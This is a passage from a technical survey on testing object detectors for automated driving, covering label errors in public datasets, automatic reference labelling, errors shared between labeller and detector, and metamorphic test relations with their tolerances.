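Missing boxes far outnumber wrong classes under either setting. Penquitt and colleagues call missing annotations the main source of label errors across all four datasets. This is true under the loose setting, but under the strict one, misaligned boxes are more common than missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. KITTI's missing boxes drop from 57% of the old label count to 2.4% under the strict setting because most of them are small. A tester who cares only about large, unmistakable objects would find the old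 KITTI labels much better than the 57% figure suggests.

Some missing labels are also counted as misaligned, because an unlabelled pedestrian next to a labelled one can overlap the neighbour's box by more than 0.1. Workers on the Cityscapes training images only added objects and left the existing boxes unchanged, so the comparison could find few misaligned boxes or wrong classes there.

Some boxes are misaligned because workers followed different conventions. In an earlier project on KITTI pedestrians, described below, some workers drew a box around a partly hidden person's whole body and others around only the visible part. If 40% of the body is visible, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.4 and the comparison counts an error, though neither worker was careless. KITTI and COCO had no explicit labelling policy for the 2026 project to follow, so Penquitt and colleagues wrote their own after inspecting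 the old labels.

Relabelling did not make the class names more accurate. An expert checked 200 random old labels from each dataset and found one to six in each sample that were certainly wrong. The estimated error rate on KITTI was 3.4% for the old labels and 3.5% for the new ones, and no difference between old and new labels was statistically significant on any dataset. The eleven votes do give a measure of doubt for each object.

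### A perfect detector scored against the old labels

Suppose a detector reported exactly the 63,348 objects in the new KITTI labels, and a tester scored it against the 39,597 old ones without excluding anything. Even if every old label found a match, the other 23,751 detections would count as false positives, and precision would be

39,597/63,348 = 62.5%.

The tester would conclude that more than a third of the detector's boxes were wrong, although a majority of workers had recognised the object in each of those boxes.

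The true figure would be even lower, because some old boxes are too badly placed to match. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the 22,710 missing and 7,167 misaligned boxes would all be false positives, leaving 33,471 matches. Precision is then 52.8% and recall is 84.5%. KITTI's threshold for cars is 0.7, which would reduce the number of matches further.

KITTI's official scoring is much more lenient. According to cvlibs, it does not count a detection as a false positive if it is inside a don't-care region or below the minimum height, which is 25 pixels at the moderate difficulty used for ranking. Of the 22,710 missing boxes, 16,060 are inside don't-care regions, and excluding small boxes as well leaves 1,865. If the detector matched every old label and had only those 1,865 extra boxes, its precision would be 39,597/(39,597 + 1,865) = 95.5%. Counting as errors the 4,517 misaligned boxes that remain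 after the same exclusions lowers it to about 85%.

Don't-care regions prevent false alarms by the oracle, but they also hide faults, because a detection there never counts as a false positive even if the detector reports a pedestrian where there is none. A tester who reuses KITTI labels with a different scoring script should check that the script ignores detections in these regions, because otherwise it will count thousands of real cars as false positives.

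According to cvlibs, people could not recognise about 2% of the boxes in KITTI's "hard" category, so recall there can be at most 98%.

### How scores and rankings change

Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors against both the old and the new labels. Three had been trained on the old labels of the dataset they were tested on. The other three are open-vocabulary detectors, which take the names of the classes to look for as text, and they ran without further training on the individual datasets. The tests used COCO's scoring protocol, which averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and counted only new labels with at least 80% of the votes. Against the new labels, every detector scored lower on COCO and higher on Cityscapes. Grounding DINO, one of the open-vocabulary detectors, fell from 56.9 to 52.1 on COCO.

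KITTI changed the most. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's old labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3, while Grounding DINO, which had no training on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Grounding DINO also rose in the rankings, from fourth to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes. On COCO and Pascal VOC, only models with adjacent ranks swapped places, so Penquitt and colleagues' statement that model rankings remain largely stable fits those two datasets better than KITTI and Cityscapes.

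RT-DETR-L and the other detectors trained on KITTI had learned to leave out distant cars, because thousands of their training images had no labels for them. When Penquitt and colleagues trained three detectors on the new labels, the detectors' AP rose by 28 to 34 points against the new labels and fell by 36 to 44 against the old ones. A KITTI score therefore depends in large part on how closely a detector follows KITTI's labelling policy, and a comparison between an outside model and one trained on the benchmark's own labels will favour the latter.

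Soft labels make it possible to score the class without forcing a choice on ambiguous objects. The score compares the detector's probabilities with the workers' votes, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the votes are 0.73 car and 0.27 van and the detector's output is 0.95 car and 0.05 van, the distance is 0.22 and the similarity is 0.78. With hard labels, the detector would get full marks for "car" despite being too sure. On COCO, the average distance for correctly located objects ranged from 0.25 for the detector Faster R-CNN to 0.75 for OWL-ViT. Across models and datasets, AP was uncorrelated with this distance (a correlation of −0.02), so a high AP doesn't show that a detector is unsure about the objects that people are unsure about. For a pass or fail test, the simplest use of soft labels is probably to set aside the objects on which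 the workers disagreed and report them separately.

### What labelling costs

The 2026 project paid for 5,000 hours of crowd work at €4.50 an hour, or €22,500, through a provider in India. Penquitt and colleagues logged the average time for each kind of task, which makes it possible to estimate the cost of a single KITTI image:

- Points: 7 classes × 3 workers × 3.47 s = 73 s per image.
- Boxes: 2 workers × 7.34 s = 15 s per object.
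- Votes: 18 s per object for 11 votes and 47 s for 22. The average over all objects is about 34 s.

With 8.8 objects per image, the total is about 8.3 minutes per image, or 57 seconds per object. At €4.50 an hour, this comes to 62 cents per image and 7 cents per object, not counting the experts' time for reviews and duplicates. At €30 an hour, the same object would cost 47 cents.

A ten-minute drive recorded at ten frames a second contains 6,000 images. Labelling all of them this way would take about 830 hours, which helps explain why the developers Lou and colleagues interviewed complained about the time it took to prepare recordings. These timings are for boxes in single images. A 3D box with a heading and a track identifier takes more work.

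### Searching for label errors with a trained detector

Since labelling everything again is expensive, researchers have looked for ways to find the errors in existing labels and send only the suspicious places to people. The usual approach is to run a trained detector on the labelled images and look at where the two disagree. If the detector reports a cyclist where there is no label, either the detector or the annotator has made a mistake. (Temporal-logic monitors have found inconsistent KITTI labels too, as a later section describes.)

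A reviewer can't look at every disagreement. When Penquitt and colleagues ran Grounding DINO on KITTI at a very low confidence cut-off, the disagreements included practically every known label error, but only 1.8% of them were label errors, about one in 56. The methods therefore differ mainly in how they rank the disagreements:

- Confidence ranking puts the detector's most confident unmatched boxes first.
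- Loss inspection uses the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The loss is large where a label and the detector's prediction conflict, so the method flags the objects with the largest loss.
- ObjectLab computes a label-quality score for the whole image. In the 2026 comparison, each unmatched box received the detector's confidence multiplied by one minus that score, so confident boxes in badly labelled images came first.
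- MetaDetect trains a second model to estimate whether a detection is correct. An unmatched box that this model considers correct is a likely label error.

The table gives the results on KITTI. A true positive here is a flagged box that was a real label error. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| | Precision (loose) | Recall (loose) | F1 (loose) | F1 (strict) |
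|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every disagreement | 1.8% | 100% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Confidence ranking | 56.6% | 62.3% | 59.3% | 28.8% |
| ObjectLab | 41.0% | 33.5% | 36.9% | 25.4% |
| MetaDetect | 51.2% | 15.9% | 24.3% | 40.7% |
| Loss inspection | 21.3% | 24.8% | 22.9% | 7.2% |

Under the loose setting, plain confidence ranking had the highest F1 on all four datasets. Under the strict setting, MetaDetect was well ahead on KITTI and slightly ahead on COCO and Pascal VOC. Loss inspection was at a disadvantage because it needs a two-stage detector and so ran on the weaker Cascade R-CNN. With that detector, confidence ranking reached an F1 of only 29.3% on KITTI under the loose setting, so the choice of detector seems to matter more than the ranking method.

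All of these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Penquitt and colleagues set each method's cut-off where its F1 was highest. A tester can't do this, because it requires already knowing the label errors they are looking for.

### Why artificial errors are easier to find

Earlier work had reported better results for such methods, mostly on synthetic errors. Researchers make these by deliberately damaging labels, for example by deleting boxes, moving them or changing their class. They then know which labels are wrong and can count how many a method finds. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* compares its results with the earlier ones and concludes that the gap between synthetic and real errors is large.

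The likely reason is that synthetic and real errors affect different objects. A randomly deleted box belongs to an object that an annotator noticed, so a detector will probably notice it too. The objects that annotators actually miss are mostly small, hidden or in a crowd. Only 1,179 of KITTI's 22,710 missing objects are at least 40 pixels high. Unlike random deletions, real omissions are also systematic, so a detector trained on the same labels learns to omit the same objects, which leaves no disagreement to flag.

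*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a network on artificial label errors to find real ones. The network did find real errors, but according to the paper, the simulated errors probably do not cover the whole range of possible ones. To measure how well an error finder works on a particular dataset, a tester still needs a carefully relabelled sample of that dataset.

### Correcting the errors

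A year before the four-dataset project, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) combined automatic search with human review in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. Their framework, Rechecked, runs a detector, ranks its disagreements with the labels by one of the methods above, and shows the flagged boxes to crowdworkers. The workers' votes form a soft label, which is used to decide whether to correct the dataset.

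One team tested its method on the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which had 896 pedestrian labels. To get reference labels, the team first had people carefully label all the images. Some workers drew boxes directly, others started from points, and experts merged the two sets. The team then asked whether each box contained a real human and what the person was doing, rather than whether it contained a pedestrian. The soft label was the share of "human" votes multiplied by the share of "standing or walking" votes, so shares of 0.9 and 0.8 gave a label of 0.72. When experts checked 200 images, they found 377 labelled pedestrians and two that had been missed, a miss rate of 0.5%.

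Compared with this reference, the old labels had 384 errors among pedestrians at least 25 pixels high outside the don't-care regions. Workers had overlooked 228 pedestrians and drawn poor boxes for another 156. The number of overlooked pedestrians also depends heavily on the settings, ranging from 42 to 683.

The search found most of the errors at low cost but could not find all of them. The main comparison, which included the don't-care regions but required 80% of the votes, had 330 errors. The detector YOLOX proposed boxes for at most 186 of them and Cascade R-CNN for at most 260, so the detectors missed between 21% and 44% of the errors, which no ranking or review could then recover. With small and ambiguous pedestrians included, they missed up to 66%. The detectors had seen few small pedestrians in training and seldom proposed any. Still, most of the detector-based methods found 150 to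 200 errors at no greater cost than the cheapest manual labelling.

The quality of the review matters as much as the search. Drawing a box directly took 44 seconds of paid time, and starting from points took 93 seconds. The table shows the cost of deciding whether a box contained a pedestrian.

| Review of one box | Votes per box | Time per box | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it a pedestrian?" | 11 | 38 s | 0.41 |
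| "Is it human?" and "What is it doing?" | 22 | 57 s | 0.29 |
| Both questions, with extra votes on disputed boxes | 33 | 78 s | 0.26 |
| Careful reference, with votes on duplicates pooled | 48 | 125 s | 0.24 |

Asking a single question introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues found that the low-quality strategies added more errors than they removed. With an interval 0.41 wide, chance alone can move a doubtful box across the threshold. The comparison favors the two-question versions, because the reference rests on answers to those two questions. Cheap review also did better when small pedestrians were included, and in some of those settings it found the most errors. For a test set, though, a wrong correction is worse than a known gap in the labels, so a small budget is better spent on many votes for the highest-ranked boxes than on a few votes for every box.

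## Producing reference labels automatically

Labelling a ten-minute drive by hand takes hundreds of hours, so testers have software label most recordings and use people to check the results. The software can carry labels over from another sensor, infer them from a map and from how objects move, run a large model over the finished recording, or read them out of a simulator. These methods make different errors, and an error does the most harm when the tested detector makes the same one, because comparing the two then doesn't reveal it.

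### Carrying labels from one sensor to another

Zhou, Berrio and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving*, tested neural networks that mark which pixels of a camera image show road. Shadows and glare confuse such networks but hardly affect a LiDAR, which supplies its own light. The group drove a small electric vehicle around the University of Sydney campus every week for six months and made the road labels from the LiDAR data:

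1. Correct each scan for the vehicle's motion during the scan, and filter out stray points such as blowing leaves.
2. On each of six LiDAR rings on the ground, start at the point where the vehicle's path crosses the ring. That point must be drivable, because the vehicle drove over it without a collision.
3. Move outwards along the ring, measuring the angle between neighbouring points, and stop where it exceeds a threshold, typically at a kerb. The points inside are road.
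4. Add the 20 scans before the image and the 5 after it, using wheel encoders and a motion sensor to line them up. The combined points cover about two thirds of the road in the image, whereas a single scan leaves a large gap in front of the vehicle.
5. Project the points into the image, using the LiDAR's position relative to the camera and the camera's focal length.

The score is the share of these road pixels that the network also marks as road. On a drive with almost no shadows, many images scored above 98%. On a drive with strong shadows, the scores had a second, smaller peak at about 84%, mainly from partly shaded places such as the road under trees. Each score has a GPS position, so Zhou and colleagues could plot the scores on a map and found low scores at the entrance and exit of an underground car park.

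The score counts only the road the network missed. A network that marked every pixel as road would score 100%, although it would let the car drive onto the pavement. A tester could fix this by also labelling the points just beyond the kerb as "not road". The experiments also did not compare the LiDAR labels with hand-drawn ones. Instead, the group looked at images and judged that scores above 95% were generally acceptable and scores below 85% generally meant a significant failure.

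A calibration error shifts every label. The camera's image was 1,928 pixels wide and covered 100 degrees, which gives a focal length of about 964/tan(50°) = 809 pixels, ignoring lens distortion. If the tester's value for the angle between LiDAR and camera is wrong by one degree, the labels move by about 14 pixels. On a road hundreds of pixels wide, this makes the labels wrong only at the edges. But a pedestrian 60 cm wide and 40 m away covers just 12 pixels, so the label would lie entirely beside the pedestrian and a perfect detection would fail the test.

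Adding up scans also works only for stationary objects. The 25 scans span 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 25 m, so a tester labeling traffic this way has to track each vehicle and correct for its motion.

Other projects start from measured positions. *Towards Auto-Generated Ground Truth for Evaluation of Perception Systems in Agriculture* proposes surveying static objects in a field with high-precision satellite positioning and projecting them into the images and point clouds recorded by farm machinery. In *Towards a Reference Data Generation Framework for Performance Assessment of Perception Systems*, Defraiteur, Rodriguez Florez and colleagues combine three data sources, including a very precise 3D map.

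All of this depends on the two sensors failing at different times. Zhou and colleagues criticise an earlier method by Ramanagopal and colleagues that compares detections from two cameras, because shadows and lighting can affect both cameras at once. A LiDAR avoids that problem, but a truck that hides a cyclist from the camera usually also hides the cyclist from a LiDAR on the same roof.

### Size and class from the map and from motion

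Reference labels can be produced after an object has driven or walked past, using observations that the detector did not have when it had to estimate the object's class and size. *Automated 3D Object Reference Generation for the Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Philipp, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes software that derives labels in this way from the objects the car has already perceived. For size, the software uses only measurements from situations where the object is likely to be clearly visible, given where the sensors are mounted. For class, it looks for typical movement profiles and for interactions with infrastructure in an HD map, a detailed digital map of the road. For example, something that waits at a kerb and then crosses at walking pace on a marked crossing is probably a pedestrian.

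Compared with manual labels based on camera images, the class was right in up to 93.7% of cases, which leaves about one object in 16 wrong. The typical error (root mean square) was 37.5 cm in length and 24.1 cm in width. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, a label that is too small by these amounts but correctly centred has an IoU with the true box of

(4.125 × 1.56)/(4.5 × 1.8) = 0.79.

A perfect detection would still pass at a threshold of 0.7, but the label's error alone uses up about two thirds of the tolerance.

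The larger problem is that the method labels only objects the car perceived. If the module never reports a pedestrian, there is nothing to process afterwards, so the reference omits the pedestrian too. Testers can therefore use these labels to check the class and size of detected objects, but not to measure how many objects the module missed. The labels are also least reliable for objects that behave unusually, such as a cyclist riding slowly along the pavement.

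### Running a large model over the finished recording

A detector running in a car has a fraction of a second to process each frame and cannot use future frames. An offboard detector runs after the drive, so it can use a larger model and the whole recording. If another car is half hidden in one frame but in full view two seconds later, the offboard detector can use the later frame to estimate the car's length in the earlier one, since the length doesn't change.

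Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, built such a labeller at Waymo. It works in five steps:

1. A large detector finds objects in each frame, using five consecutive LiDAR scans. It runs on ten rotated copies of the scene, and the program merges the results.
2. A tracker links the boxes of the same object across frames.
3. For each object, the program cuts out all LiDAR points in or near its boxes over the whole recording.
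4. A simple classifier decides from the track whether the object moved, which it gets right for more than 99% of vehicles.
5. For a parked car, one network merges all the points and predicts a single box for the entire recording. For a moving car, another network slides along the track and predicts a box for each frame from the nearby points and the shape of the path.

Most of the benefit comes from treating each object separately. Vehicle AP was 74.6 with one scan, 76.3 with five and 77.0 with ten, so giving the detector more scans of the whole scene soon gave little further improvement. The rotated copies raised the five-scan detector's AP to 79.7, and the object-by-object steps raised it to 84.5.

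Qi and colleagues compared the automatic labeller with people by having three experienced labellers relabel five recordings, then scoring both people and machine against Waymo's published labels. Its successor *DetZero* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the same test. *DetZero* runs the tracker forwards and backwards in time, keeps lost tracks open until the recording ends, and estimates one size for the whole track. The table gives the AP for vehicles.

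| Labels | 3D IoU 0.7 | 3D IoU 0.8 | IoU from above 0.7 | IoU from above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.5 | 60.5 | 93.9 | 86.3 |
| Qi and colleagues | 85.4 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 87.6 |
| DetZero | 90.2 | 67.6 | 95.2 | 90.0 |

The machine labels were about as good as a person's in 2021 and better in 2023. However, the test covers only vehicles, in five recordings of about 20 seconds each. According to Ma and colleagues, the people relabelled from single frames, whereas the published labels and the machine's were both based on many frames. The machine had also learned Waymo's labelling conventions from its training data. It is therefore safer to conclude that an offboard model reproduces careful labels of vehicles better than a person who looks at one frame at a time. The people's AP was 60.5 at a 3D IoU of 0.8, so labels of this kind are too imprecise for such a strict threshold.

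Pedestrians are harder to label automatically. On a busy intersection, the 2021 labeller missed people who were sitting and heavily occluded objects. DetZero labelled fewer pedestrians than human annotators did, and the ones it missed included hard, distant cases. Ma and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why a small detector trained partly on DetZero's labels scored higher on pedestrians than one trained only on human labels (78.9 against 77.5), since it reported fewer false positives. In a test set, however, the missing labels are a defect because they favour detectors that miss distant pedestrians.

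Complete tracks are even harder to produce automatically. Ma and colleagues counted a track as found only if a single predicted track matched at least 80% of its boxes. By this measure, DetZero found 58% of vehicle tracks and 52% of pedestrian tracks, so a tester should check such labels before using them to count identity switches.

### Foundation models as labellers

Qi and colleagues had to train their labeller on Waymo's human labels. A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, can label objects without that step. For images, the user typically names the class, and the model outlines every instance. *IndoorCrowd* (2026), a dataset of people in indoor scenes, compares three such labellers with human labels on 620 frames. SAM 3, a segmentation model from Meta, found between 88% and 98% of the people, depending on the scene, but in the most crowded scene it produced 3,596 outlines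 for 2,128 people, and only 52% of them were correct. GroundingSAM combines a text-guided detector with an earlier segmentation model. Between 83% and 93% of its outlines were correct, but it found only 47% of the people in one scene.

If a tester used these outlines as labels without correction, a perfect detector would score badly against both sets. Against SAM 3's labels in the crowded scene, it would find only 52% of the labelled people, because the rest don't exist. Against GroundingSAM's labels in its worst scene, more than half of its correct detections would count as false positives. *IndoorCrowd* recommends SAM 3 as a starting point for human correction, because deleting a false outline is easier than noticing a missing one.

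Converting image outlines to 3D boxes adds errors. *OpenBox* (2025) outlines objects with image models and then fits 3D boxes to the LiDAR points inside the outlines. The image models become unreliable in bad weather, and their errors carry over to the boxes. Pedestrians and cyclists change shape as they move, so the method often falls back on a fixed size for the class, which is frequently too large or too small. Distant objects return too few laser points to fit a box precisely.

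A vision-language model can also supply knowledge that isn't in the recording. Chen, Khaitan and Djuric (2026), in *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information*, did this at the self-driving company Aurora. An offboard detector first locates each vehicle. The program then picks the camera with the largest view of the vehicle at each moment and sends up to ten cropped images to the model. The prompt asks whether the vehicle is too hidden to identify, what its make, model and generation are, whether its owner has modified it, and what its factory length, width and height were. Human labellers then start from a box of that size.

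On 3,821 vehicles, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, was off by 26 cm in length, 8 cm in width and 8 cm in height on average. As a baseline, Chen and colleagues gave every sedan, SUV, pickup, van and hatchback a fixed size for its type, taking the correct type from the human labels. The baseline's errors were 30, 12 and 9 cm. The gain came partly from the prompt. When they asked the same model for the dimensions directly, the length error was 31 cm, slightly worse than the baseline.

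Some of the remaining error comes from the human labels. One Volvo SUV was partly hidden, and the LiDAR had hit only its rear half, so the human-drawn box was 62 cm too short. On Waymo's public data, the model's width error rose to 25 cm, largely because Waymo's boxes may include the side mirrors, which factory widths exclude. Waymo's label for one Toyota Prius was 40 cm wider than the car's factory width. The model's boxes were about as long as before, but their average IoU with Waymo's labels was only 0.77, so a tester needs to settle the labelling policy before mixing labels from the two sources. The model also flagged 17% of vehicles as modified and made larger errors on them, so a tester can send those vehicles for human review.

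### Reading the truth out of a simulator

*MoDitector* uses the simulator's true boxes to work out whether perception caused a crash. It runs the open-source driving system Pylot in the CARLA simulator and records both Pylot's boxes and the true ones at every moment. The perception error is

error = 1 − (1/N) × Σ [(D − d)/D × IoU],

where N is the number of detected objects within the perception range D, and d is an object's distance from the car. The method blames perception for a collision if this error exceeded 0.5 at some point in the last half second and the prediction, planning and control modules stayed within their own limits.

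This oracle can give the wrong verdict even when the reference boxes are exact. The sum covers only detected objects, so if Pylot finds a nearby parked car perfectly and misses a pedestrian, the error stays low. The distance weight also makes the oracle reject some correct detections. If the range is 100 m and the only object is a car 60 m away, a perfect box gives an error of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is over the limit. A matching rule that counts missed objects and does not penalise distance would avoid both problems.

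Unlike a recording, the simulator can also rerun a collision with the perception errors corrected. *MoDitector* did this for each collision it had attributed to perception, replacing Pylot's boxes with the true ones from the first perception error onwards. On average over three repetitions, 49.3 of 55.3 collisions (89.2%) disappeared. In some of the others, the later modules may have made an unsafe decision even with perfect boxes. The rerun shows that the oracle seldom attributed a collision to perception wrongly, but not how often it missed collisions that perception caused, because *ModitEctor* reran only the collisions it had flagged.

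A simulator's object list includes cars hidden behind buildings, so the tester needs a visibility rule before counting undetected cars as misses. The labels are also exact only for simulated images and point clouds, which differ from real ones in texture, lighting and noise. Tang and colleagues treat the gap between simulator and road testing as one of the main topics of their survey. A detector might pass in the simulator and fail on a real road. It might also fail on a simulated pedestrian only because the pedestrian looks artificial, a problem that also affects generated images in metamorphic tests. Simulator labels are therefore most useful for finding faults and tracing their causes, and a tester should try to reproduce important failures with real data.

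### When labeller and detector miss the same pedestrians

Suppose a recording contains 1,000 pedestrians, and the detector and the automatic labeller each miss 50 of them. If their misses are independent, the labeller also misses 5% of the 50 that the detector misses, or 2.5 on average. If they tend to miss the same people, the labeller might miss 30 of those 50.

| | Independent misses | 60% shared |
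|---|---|---|
| Missed by both | 2.5 | 30 |
| Missed by the detector only | 47.5 | 20 |
| Missed by the labeller only | 47.5 | 20 |
| Pedestrians with a label | 950 | 950 |
| Miss rate the test shows | 47.5/950 = 5.0% | 20/950 = 2.1% |

With independent errors, the measured miss rate is correct even though 5% of the labels are missing. With shared errors, it is less than half the true rate. The number of apparent false positives also falls, from 47.5 to 20, because the labeller overlooks fewer of the pedestrians that the detector finds. Both measurements make the detector look better, although its actual performance hasn't changed.

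Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. A second detector that misses 3% of pedestrians, independently of the labeller, would have a measured miss rate of 3.0% and rank below the detector that misses 5% but has a measured rate of 2.1%. This could easily happen if one team trained its detector on the labeller's output and another team did not.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how strongly the errors of separate neural networks go together. If two networks both fail with probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the share of one network's failures that the other repeats is

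ρ × (1 − p) + p.

With p = 5%, a correlation of 0.6 gives 62%, so the example above is in a realistic range. The group trained pairs of image classifiers on handwritten letters and on small photographs. Pairs trained on the same data had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training the two networks on separate data lowered this to about 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs, while changing the network's design or starting weights made almost no difference. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the networks less accurate. Giving the networks views of a 3D object from different directions helped more, though their errors were still not independent.

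These were toy tasks with error rates of 9% to 34%, and Gottschalk and colleagues note that the results do not transfer directly to camera, LiDAR and radar. A pedestrian detector and a much larger offboard labeller might share fewer errors than two similar classifiers, or more if both learned from the same labels. A tester should assume that they share errors until measurements show otherwise. The best ways to reduce shared errors are to train the labeller on different data and to give it a different sensor.

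The same dependence affects methods that use no reference labels. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023) estimates each sensor's reliability from a model of several sensors that observe the same scene. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) shows that road tests of such a system are feasible if the sensors vote and their errors depend only weakly on one another. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the dependence is weak takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. In their best case, that means 1.5 trillion labelled frames to show that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's.

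### Judging a release with machine labels

Machine labels are good enough when their likely errors are small compared with the release limit and unlikely to coincide with the detector's. The clearest case is a limit on detecting vehicles in plain view at a 3D IoU of 0.7, where offboard labels matched or beat human relabelling. Machine labels also work well for finding where and when a detector gets worse, as Zhou and colleagues did with their campus map, because a drop from 98% to 84% on a shaded street is much larger than a small label error. When comparing two versions of a detector, the tester should make sure that both were trained on the same amount of the labeller's output.

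Testing whether a detector meets a limit on missed pedestrians requires a human-checked sample. If the limit were 3%, the detector in the example would pass with a measured miss rate of 2.1%, although it really misses 5%. The sample matters most in rain, at long range, and for half-hidden or seated people, where the automatic labellers are known to be weak.

People should label randomly chosen frames from scratch, without seeing the machine's boxes. If they review only the places where detector and labeller disagree, they will correct the 40 pedestrians that one of the two missed but not the 30 that both missed. The measured miss rate would still be 20/970, about 2.1%. Showing them the machine's boxes is risky because crowdworkers in the KITTI and COCO relabelling project often accepted a suggested class, and reviewers may likewise accept that a patch of street without a box is empty.

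The size of the sample depends on how small a shared miss rate the tester wants to rule out. If people check n pedestrians and find none that both detector and labeller missed, the tester can be 95% confident that the shared miss rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out 0.5% therefore takes about 600 pedestrians without a single shared miss. The same person in 50 consecutive frames counts once, since those frames are nearly copies of one another. If there are shared misses, the tester can add them to the machine's result. In the example, the test shows that the detector missed 2.1% of the 95% of pedestrians with a label, and the sample shows that both missed 3% of all pedestrians, so the true miss rate is

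0.021 × 0.95 + 0.03 = 5%.

A separate sample for each of ten conditions, such as night, rain and long range, would need 6,000 pedestrians in total. Labelling them would take about 95 hours at the 57 seconds per object estimated earlier for boxes in single images, and longer for 3D boxes. The sample can stay this small because it is only used to measure the labeller's blind spots, while the machine labels cover the rest of the recordings.

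## Writing metamorphic relations for camera images

Every new recording needs new reference labels, even when software does most of the labelling. A metamorphic test compares the module's outputs for related inputs, so it can start from any image the tester already has, even an unlabelled one.

### The steps of a test

1. Choose a source image, such as a street scene from a recorded drive.
2. Choose a transformation, such as darkening, and apply it to make the follow-up image.
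3. Write down the relation, which states what the follow-up output should be, given the source output.
4. Set the tolerance, which is how far the follow-up output may differ from that expectation and still pass.
5. Run the module on both images with the same settings and compare.

Here d(i) is the object list that the module outputs for image i, and t is the transformation. Relations for camera images fall into three kinds.

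| Kind of relation | Example | Expected follow-up output |
|---|---|---|
| Output unchanged | Add rain or darken the image | d(i) |
| Output changed in step | Mirror the image, or turn a red traffic light green | t(d(i)), the source output after the same change |
| Output extended | Paste in another car | d(i) plus the new car |

If the tester mirrors an image 1,600 pixels wide, a car's box that spans x = 400 to x = 600 should then span x = 1,000 to x = 1,200. The tester calculates the expected position from the module's output on the original image, so the test needs no label.

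The extended kind also has a weaker form, which allows any additions. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, explain it with a program that looks for lesions in a medical image I. If the tester attaches an independent region to make a larger image I′, the program should still find everything it found before:

detect(I) ⊆ detect(I′).

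This form catches a lesion that disappears, but it accepts any number of invented ones.

One useful test applies no transformation. Duran, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems*, call this the identity relation, meaning that the same image, run twice, should give the same output. They tested MediaPipe Holistic, which locates body landmarks such as shoulders and wrists. In its mode for single images, both runs gave identical results, so any later difference had to come from the transformation. If the two runs differ, the tolerance has to be at least as wide as that difference. A module that carries tracks over from earlier frames may fail this test unless the tester resets it between runs.

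### How the tolerance decides the verdict

Suppose a detector reports two cars in a daytime photograph. Car A is near and its box is 200 pixels wide, while car B is far away and its box is 40 pixels wide. The tester darkens the image and expects the same output. Instead, both boxes shift 8 pixels to the right. The detector's confidence in A stays at about 0.90, but its confidence in B drops from 0.62 to 0.48.

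By the earlier formula for shifted boxes, the IoU is 192/208 = 0.92 for car A and 32/48 = 0.67 for car B.

| Tolerance | Car A | Car B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU at least 0.5, confidence at least 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.67 | Pass |
| IoU at least 0.7, confidence at least 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.67 | Fail |
| IoU at least 0.5, confidence at least 0.5 | 0.92 | Below the cut-off | Fail |
| Centres within 10 pixels, confidence at least 0.3 | 8 pixels | 8 pixels | Pass |

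The same pair of outputs passes twice and fails twice. The failure in the third row is the most misleading, because the detector still located car B well and only its confidence fell below the cut-off. A tester can avoid such failures by using a higher cut-off for the source image than for the follow-up. The detector would still have to find car B again, since it scored 0.62 in the source image, but its score of 0.48 in the follow-up would be enough.

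### Relations that expect the same output

DeepTest (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) is an early example. It tested three neural networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, that had placed well in a public self-driving challenge. Each maps a camera image to a steering angle, expressed as a number between −1 and 1, where the two ends represent 25 degrees in either direction. DeepTest applied changes such as blurring, rotating, shifting or brightening the images and adding rain or fog. It also searched for combinations of changes that activated parts of the network that earlier images had not.

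The angle should stay nearly the same, but a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles, so exact equality would raise many false alarms. Tian and colleagues therefore allowed an error of

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where θₜ is the network's angle for the changed image, θ̂ is the human label for the original, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unchanged images. The factor λ sets the tolerance. Because the formula contains θ̂, this version needs a label for every source image. A label-free version would put the network's own angle for the original image in its place.

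The table shows how many violations DeepTest reported across the three networks as λ grew.

| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Combined changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

Tian and colleagues settled on λ = 5, inspected the 6,339 violations and judged 130 to be false alarms. This tolerance is wide. With Rambo's error of 0.05, the formula allows a deviation of √0.25 = 0.5, or 12.5 degrees. With Epoch's error of 0.10, it allows about 17.7 degrees, so less accurate networks are allowed larger deviations. Epoch had the largest error on unchanged images and the fewest violations, 393 against Rambo's 4,854. Testers comparing networks should use the same tolerance, in degrees, for all of them.

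The count for simple changes also leaves out every setting that changed the network's average error by more than 0.03. Tian and colleagues excluded these settings because a large rotation changes the correct steering angle, so the relation no longer holds. But the filter also removes settings that leave the correct angle unchanged and that the network handles badly. If a network fails on most dark images, for example, the count leaves those images out.

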